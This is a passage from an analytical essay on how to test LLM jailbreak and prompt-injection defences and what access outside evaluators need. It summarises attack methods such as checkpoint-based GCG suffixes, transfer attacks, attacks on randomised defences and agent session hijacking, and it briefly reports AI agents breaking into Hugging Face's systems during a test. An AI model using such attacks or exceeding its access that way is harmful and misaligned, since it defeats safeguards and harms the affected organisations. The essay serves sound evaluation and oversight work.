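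For the other test, the team used a surrogate, its own SecAlign version of Llama 3. It used that model's checkpoints to build a universal suffix, meant to work on many different prompts, and then tried the suffix unchanged on Meta-SecAlign-8B. Meta had built that model from a slightly newer Llama model and trained it with an improved version of SecAlign. The suffix succeeded on 63.9% of 198 new prompts, while a suffix built with ordinary GCG on the same surrogate never succeeded. Suffixes built on the Mistral and Qwen versions also failed every time, which fits the earlier finding that attacks transfer mostly within a model family.

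An attacker with text-only access to Meta's model could therefore have exploited the weakness, but only by preparing the suffix on a closely related model whose checkpoints they had. Anyone with enough computing power can train such a model, because SecAlign's code is public. If the target is a closed model with a private defence, an attacker has no obvious way to get one.

Yang's team also notes that other researchers have since broken these defences with realistic attacks. For example, a reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ in every case they tried, without using gradients. This supports the claim that the weaknesses are real, but it also means that testers could have found them without checkpoints. Yang and colleagues argue, however, that a designer can't count on thinking of the right attack before release. Checkpoints let a designer run a much stronger test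 using an attack that already exists.

Most of these experiments used the same harmless injected instruction, which limits how far the results generalise. In a check with 20 different instructions, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 15% for GCG with the same number of steps. The advantage was smaller for jailbreaks. On a version of Llama 3 with extra safety training, the success rate rose from an already fairly high 56% with ordinary GCG to 68% with checkpoints, as measured by a judge that detects refusal phrases. The suffixes in that test had only five tokens.

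### When white-box tests are the flattering ones

Chen and colleagues also ran their white-box attack on three defences that randomly change the input before the model reads it. One replaces each token with a random one 25% of the time, and another hides tokens at the same rate; in both, a second model then tries to repair the text. The third, SmoothLLM, changes individual characters. The attack had reduced the measured robustness of the deterministic defences to almost zero, but with these three it was still between 62% and 88%.

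Some of that robustness may be genuine. If a defence changes each token in a 20-token suffix with a probability of 25%, all 20 remain unchanged only about 0.3% of the time (0.75^20), so a suffix that works only when every token is in place will nearly always fail.

But the noise also interferes with the search. I²-GCG compares hundreds of candidate suffixes at each step and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Suppose one candidate's loss is 0.05 lower than another's on average, but the random changes typically move each measurement by 0.5. The attacker would have to measure each candidate about 800 times to see the difference clearly. With 512 candidates, each step would take about 400,000 measurements. An attacker who measures each candidate once is choosing almost at random, and will miss good suffixes even if many exist. The team reports that its search did not converge reliably on these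 defences within 1,000 steps.

A much simpler black-box attack, which puts examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests in front of the real request, did better than the white-box search. Under this attack, only 16% of Vicuna's replies contained a refusal when the defence replaced tokens and 30% when it hid them, compared with 82% and 86% under the white-box search. By Carlini and colleagues' rule for image classifiers, the white-box search was therefore probably failing for reasons other than the model's robustness.

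The judge may have made the simple attack look more successful than it was. The random changes sometimes turn a harmful request into a harmless one, such as changing "hack into" to "log into". The model then answers the harmless request, and a judge that only looks for refusals counts this as a successful attack. This could help explain an odd result in the same test, in which Vicuna refused 66% of the time with no defence. But the same judge found refusals in more than 90% of replies to most of the other attacks on the token-replacing defence, so the error can't be common in general.

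An adaptive test of SmoothLLM in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) had the same difficulty. Because SmoothLLM is hard to attack directly, the test optimised attacks on a surrogate for the defence and then tried them on SmoothLLM itself. These attacks were no stronger than those built for an undefended model, which could mean that SmoothLLM is robust or that the adaptation added nothing. The white-box search by Chen and colleagues got past SmoothLLM on 32% to 38% of requests, so a weak adaptation is at least a plausible explanation, although the two tests used different set-ups.

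A white-box test can fail because its attack makes poor use of the access it has, as well as because of randomness. The designers of Circuit Breakers tested it by attacking the model's embeddings, which requires more access than any text attack. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler later made three changes to that attack and succeeded 100% of the time on both released models. The original test therefore overstated robustness even though the designers had all the access they needed.

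### Lower bounds that do not depend on an attack

These results all give upper bounds on robustness, and the bounds are loose for the randomised defences. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated lower bounds, known as certificates, for detectors of harmful requests. The system makes many noisy copies of a request, runs the detector on each, and blocks the request if the detector flags more than a certain share of them.

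The calculation is simplest when the noise hides each token with probability β. Suppose the detector flags a share *p* of the noisy copies of a harmful request, and an attacker then replaces *d* of its tokens. With probability β^*d*, the noise hides all the replaced tokens, and the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. Even if the attack fools the detector on every other copy, the share it flags is at least

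*p* − (1 − β^*d*)

If β is 0.1 and *p* is 0.995, replacing two tokens leaves a share of at least 0.995 − 0.99 = 0.005. With three, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. If the system blocks anything above 0.005%, this request has a certified radius of two tokens, meaning that no attacker can get it past the system by replacing one or two tokens, whatever method they use.

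Using a related formula for noise that replaces tokens, the team certified a detector built on GPT-4o to an average radius of 2.02 tokens on the 50 harmful requests. In a separate setting that represents suffix attacks, a detector built on Llama 3 8B had an average radius of 6.41. The method needs no gradients or weights, so the team could apply it to GPT-4o, a closed model. The tester only has to know how the noise works and run the detector on many noisy copies of each request, a million in this case.

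The guarantees cover replaced tokens but not inserted or deleted ones, and they don't apply to the long, natural-sounding prompts that people write. They also cover only the detector's output, not the reply of the chat model behind it. The 6.41 refers to replacements within a padded stretch of text that follows the first ten tokens of the request. It does not mean that the detector can withstand any six-token suffix, and it is far below the 20-token length of the suffixes in the attack tests.

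The radii also depend on a very low detection threshold. The system counts a request as harmful if the detector flags more than about 5 in 100,000 noisy copies. The team chose this threshold by testing harmless prompts but did not check it on a fresh set, so the false alarm rate is uncertain. When the team raised the threshold to 10% and recalculated the radii for six combinations of detector and noise, the average radius fell to zero.

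For short requests, a much larger certified radius would be undesirable. The team estimated that removing about three key tokens is enough, on average, to take away a request's harmful meaning, so a detector that still flagged the request after that would be blocking harmless text. Certificates based on counting tokens therefore can't show whether a detector would withstand an attacker who rewrites the whole request.

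### How systematic the overstatement is

*Revisiting JBShield* describes earlier work as evidence that non-adaptive evaluation "systematically overestimates robustness". The claim is correct about the direction of the error, because any attack, including a white-box one, gives only an upper bound on robustness.

The typical size of the error is harder to judge, because the published cases are a poor sample. Most involve academic defences on open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The designers were often small teams mainly interested in building the defence, and some of their tests contained plain mistakes. A company with its own staff of attackers may test more carefully, or may have a stronger reason to publish a low attack success rate, and academic results can't show which.

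Researchers are also more likely to publish when they break a defence than when they fail to. Suppose they attack 100 defences and break 30, then publish 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Readers would see 27 broken defences and 7 that survived, and might conclude that about 80% of defences fail when the true figure is 30%. This bias matters less for Nasr and colleagues, who chose 12 well-known defences of several kinds and broke all of them at least substantially. Their result would be misleading only if many failures had gone unreported.

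Evidence from commercial systems is thinner. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both bodies access at various stages of development. OpenAI lists what it gave the British testers:

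- unreleased prototypes of its safeguards
- versions of its models with some of the guardrails removed
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse
- tests with some of the protections switched off, so that the testers could examine the others separately

The list does not mention gradients. It consists mainly of knowledge about the defence and ways to test its parts one at a time.

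According to the law firm Burges Salmon, UK AISI identified more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI changed its products and retrained its classifiers as a result. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Its testers could take control of a user's session about half the time by combining a hijacking of the agent with ordinary software flaws, which a gradient through the model would not have revealed. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

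UK AISI says its evaluations benefited from the access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. This is good evidence that inside access helps testers of commercial systems, but it doesn't show how much. Measuring that would require the same testers to attack the same system first as ordinary customers and then with the extra access, with equal time for each. The testing took place while OpenAI was still improving the safeguards, so the vulnerabilities don't necessarily contradict any robustness figure OpenAI had published.

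A fair count of how often black-box tests overstate robustness would include commercial systems whose results held up when testers were given more access, but such cases are unlikely to be made public. Only the developer, or someone it gives access, can run a gradient test on a closed model, and neither has much reason to announce that a stronger test found nothing new. Developers have even less reason to publish a test that proved their earlier figures wrong, so the lack of such reports for closed models is weak evidence that the developers' figures are accurate.

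## Which robustness claims justify the cost of gradient access?

Letting outsiders run gradient attacks on a closed model costs the developer money and carries some risk. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the developer claims. "Our quiz assistant resists jailbreaks" could mean that children typing into it won't get the answers, or that even someone with a copy of the model wouldn't get them. A tester who can only type prompts can check the first claim but not the second.

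| Claim | Access a fair test needs | Do gradients through the target matter? |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model resists its users within a query limit | Text-only access, plus any scores customers receive; a description of the defence; the same limit, or a count of what would have triggered it | No |
| A hosted model resists a patient attacker who has open surrogates | Weeks of queries without bans; token probabilities and detector scores; a description of the defence; the surrogates | Little for text, more for images and sound |
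| A model resists attackers once its weights are public or stolen | White-box access, including fine-tuning | Yes, for the weights as well as the input |
| A model resists every input in a defined set | An exhaustive check or a proof, with whatever access the method requires | Only for finding counterexamples |

### Matching the test to the claim

A query limit is part of the defence, so the test has to account for it. Suppose a developer closes an account after 20 flagged messages, and an attack takes 2,000 flagged messages to develop. The attacker then needs 100 accounts, and the protection depends on how hard they are to open. Testers can have bans switched off to save time, as long as they count the flags. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse with bans switched off. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), by the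 end of the work, developing an attack that worked across the whole system took sophisticated techniques and a large number of flags. OpenAI concludes that it would probably have caught and eventually banned a real attacker. Bans protect against people developing an attack, but someone who copies a finished one from a website may need only a single message.

A tester usually has only weeks to look for attacks, while a patient attacker may have years, and extra access can help make up the difference. With token probabilities, for example, a tester can detect a small improvement in an attack by running each prompt once. Detecting it from text alone would take thousands of replies. Adding gradients has made little measurable difference to text attacks on small models. For images, however, one backward pass can replace thousands of queries, so a tester without gradients may fall well short of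 an attacker who can send them all.

Attackers who hold the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. They can also fine-tune it until it stops refusing, so a GCG attack on the unchanged weights would be too easy a test. Giving testers the weights adds the least security risk when the developer plans to publish them anyway, because testers would only see them a few weeks before everyone else. For a closed model, robustness to these attackers matters only if someone steals the weights.

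An attack can refute a claim about every input in a set but can't prove it. Checking every input would prove it, but this is practical only for small sets. If an attacker may replace any two tokens in a ten-token request, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are 45 pairs of positions and about 46 billion possible inputs. At 1,000 runs per second, checking them all would take about a year and a half. Certificates prove the claim without checking every input, and Chen and colleagues computed one for a detector built on GPT-4o using only queries. Other proof methods track the range of possible values through each layer of a network, which requires the weights.

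### What gradient access costs

Developers worry most about theft. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes model weights as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. A tester who receives a copy of the weights has to protect them as well as the developer does. Remote access carries risks too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers who steal a tester's login details might be able to copy the weights, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor. It adds that these risks may be especially serious for interfaces that expose a model's internals.

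Gradients also reveal information about the weights. Suppose a simple model's score is *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x*, where *w* is its list of weights. The gradient of *f* with respect to *x* is *w*, so a single gradient query reveals every weight, whereas someone who saw only scores would need about one query per weight. No single gradient exposes a language model's billions of weights, but it still carries much more information than a score. One step of GCG on Llama 2 computes 640,000 slopes, but the tester receives only 20 tokens if the search runs on the developer's machines and returns just the finished suffix.

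Gradient access also requires engineering work. Software that serves customers only needs to run the model's forward pass, so the developer must maintain another version that can compute gradients, which takes more memory. Charnock and colleagues add that if the developer builds outsiders a copy of its internal systems, the copy is hard to keep up to date because developers constantly change their models, tools and permissions.

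Outside testing takes up staff time on both sides. Developers must vet the testers, supply them with computers and supervised rooms, and negotiate contracts. Few organisations are qualified to do the testing. OpenAI's staff met UK AISI's testers about once a week between May and August 2025 and built special configurations for them. Anthropic reports daily contact with government testers during critical phases. Any serious outside test, even one without gradient access, probably requires much of this time and expense. Giving gradient access to a team that already works on site with the developer's code might add little more.

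Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. The experiments on text attacks give some support to a similar claim about gradients. But a tester can learn from source code how a defence works, and that kind of knowledge helped the attacker in the test of MELON.

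Charnock, Casper and colleagues answer the security objections with precedents from other industries. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems. In patent cases, experts read a company's source code on secured computers and take no copies away. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar controls for AI evaluators and argue that on-site work can be safer than remote access. They add that, with a strict enough waiting period, an evaluator might pose less risk of leaking know-how than an employee who can move straight to a competitor. They accept that evaluators on site will see and overhear more secrets than remote testers would, and that the developer can't fully control what they learn.

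### What the substitutes can and cannot reveal

Token probabilities are enough for a random search on text but are much less useful for images. Many closed models don't return token probabilities to customers, but the developer can switch them on for a tester. Without them, the tester has to count replies or rely on a judge model that scores partial progress. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of the reply's first words depends on that reasoning, so the tester has to average over several runs even when probabilities are available.

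A detector's scores show how close a blocked message came to getting past it, but not whether the model behind the detector would have complied. Testers can find that out by trying the message on a version without safeguards. Anthropic gave government testers several versions, from unprotected to fully guarded, so that they could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added defence. The unprotected version also helped them score harmful replies precisely, because a tester can compare a jailbroken answer with one the model gives freely and see whether the attack made the answer worse.

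But the tester also has to attack the complete system, because results for its separate parts don't determine the result for the whole. Suppose a filter lets through 10% of attack messages, and the unfiltered model complies with 20% of them. If the two events are independent, 2% of the messages defeat the whole system, but the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on how much the two groups of messages overlap. An attacker will look for messages that belong to both groups.

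Documents on the defence help a tester adapt an attack to it, but the product may not match the design they describe. Some of UK AISI's findings led OpenAI to correct how it had implemented policy enforcement, and others led it to change the product's configuration. A tester who had only read the design documents could have missed both kinds of problem.

A tester who computes gradients on the developer's own machines comes closest to having full access. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. The tester can run any process on the model, including gradient attacks, changes to internal states and fine-tuning, but can't copy the weights. The tester still has to trust that the model on those machines is the one customers use. The developer may also see the attacks and train the model to resist those examples without fixing the underlying weakness. Casper's team raises this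 problem about black-box tests too.

The least demanding arrangement is for the developer to run the attacks and an outsider to check the work. OpenAI has had external assessors review the methods and evidence behind its own evaluations, and hopes to do this more often where outsiders can't practically run a test themselves. Developers can also run attacks that outsiders can't run in full, such as Checkpoint-GCG, which needs copies of the model saved during training. A reviewer might spot a lenient judge or a coding error like the mismatched template in the StruQ tests, but can't tell what an untried attack would have found. As a safeguard, the reviewer can ask the developer to run the same attack on a model with a known weakness. If the attack doesn't find that weakness, its failure on the real model is little evidence of robustness.

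The reviewer also needs to know that the developer ran the test it describes. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to weights. Topics included zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the private data behind it, and recomputation, in which a checker repeats some of the work and compares the results. In principle, such methods could confirm that a developer ran a particular attack on a particular model, but not that the attack was strong.

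### What outside testers have been given

UK AISI and CAISI received several of these substitutes in 2025. Anthropic gave them different versions of its models, prototypes of its safeguards, documents on the safeguards' design, a record of known vulnerabilities, its detailed content rules and direct access to the scores from its jailbreak classifiers. Anthropic reports that the documents helped the testers choose promising targets and that the scores helped them refine their attacks. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped the team understand the system's architecture before attacking the released product.

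Neither company's account of this work mentions weights or gradients. OpenAI says its help let UK AISI find some failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to find. Such failures matter more to a claim of robustness against a patient attacker, who may eventually find them without help, than to a claim about ordinary customers.

Most outside tests have involved less access than this. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators had typically tested models through an API, which lets other programs send queries to a model. Some evaluators tested pre-release versions or versions with safeguards removed.

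Developers promised more in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents, during an internal test, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar promise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the pledges as covering training, evaluation and deployment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how models are built. Neither description mentions weights or gradients. "Employee-like" access could include gradients if the employee studies robustness, but an employee who writes risk reports may never need them.

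Anthropic was the first developer to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving this access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. Anthropic can't block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, including details of model architecture.

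OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. As quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI lists the resources on offer as model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with staff. The terms differ between the four:

- Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will analyse model internals. This is the closest of the four to white-box access, but OpenAI wants the work mainly for monitoring and debugging its training runs, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
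- METR will sample outputs from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and look for misaligned behaviour.
- Apollo Research will query intermediate checkpoints and examine code and training data, to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- Transluce will have six weeks with a handful of models and their unedited reasoning. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the organisation states that this is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

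These projects are about alignment and monitoring, so they may produce little evidence on jailbreaks even if they go well. The checkpoints could still be useful for robustness tests. If the checkpoints covered the model's safety training and queries to them returned token probabilities, a tester could try the gradient-free version of the checkpoint attack that worked against SecAlign.

Critics say OpenAI has given less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships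 over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts the terms with METR's stated ideal, the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's commitment.

The complaints in the two news reports are about staff, messages, code and who sets the terms, not gradients. Evaluators have also put more weight on seeing models earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. An assessor who asked for gradients might not get them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's agreement lets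 OpenAI withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not because the information would look bad. A developer could refuse a request for gradients for any of those three reasons.

### What the rules require

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Appendix 3.5 of the code's Safety and Security chapter, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Taken alone, that sentence specifies who does the testing but not their level of access, so a text-only test could satisfy it.

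The Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. They must also publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A developer could meet these requirements, as Charnock and colleagues summarise them, without letting an auditor compute a gradient.

Article 92 of the AI Act goes further by giving the European Commission the power to demand access to general-purpose models. The Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either to investigate systemic risks or to judge whether the developer complies with the law when the information it has gathered is not enough. It can request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code, and must give its reasons. A developer who refuses risks a fine. The article doesn't mention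 weights or gradients, but its wording is broad enough that the Commission could argue for either. A developer worried about theft could offer to compute the gradients on its own machines.
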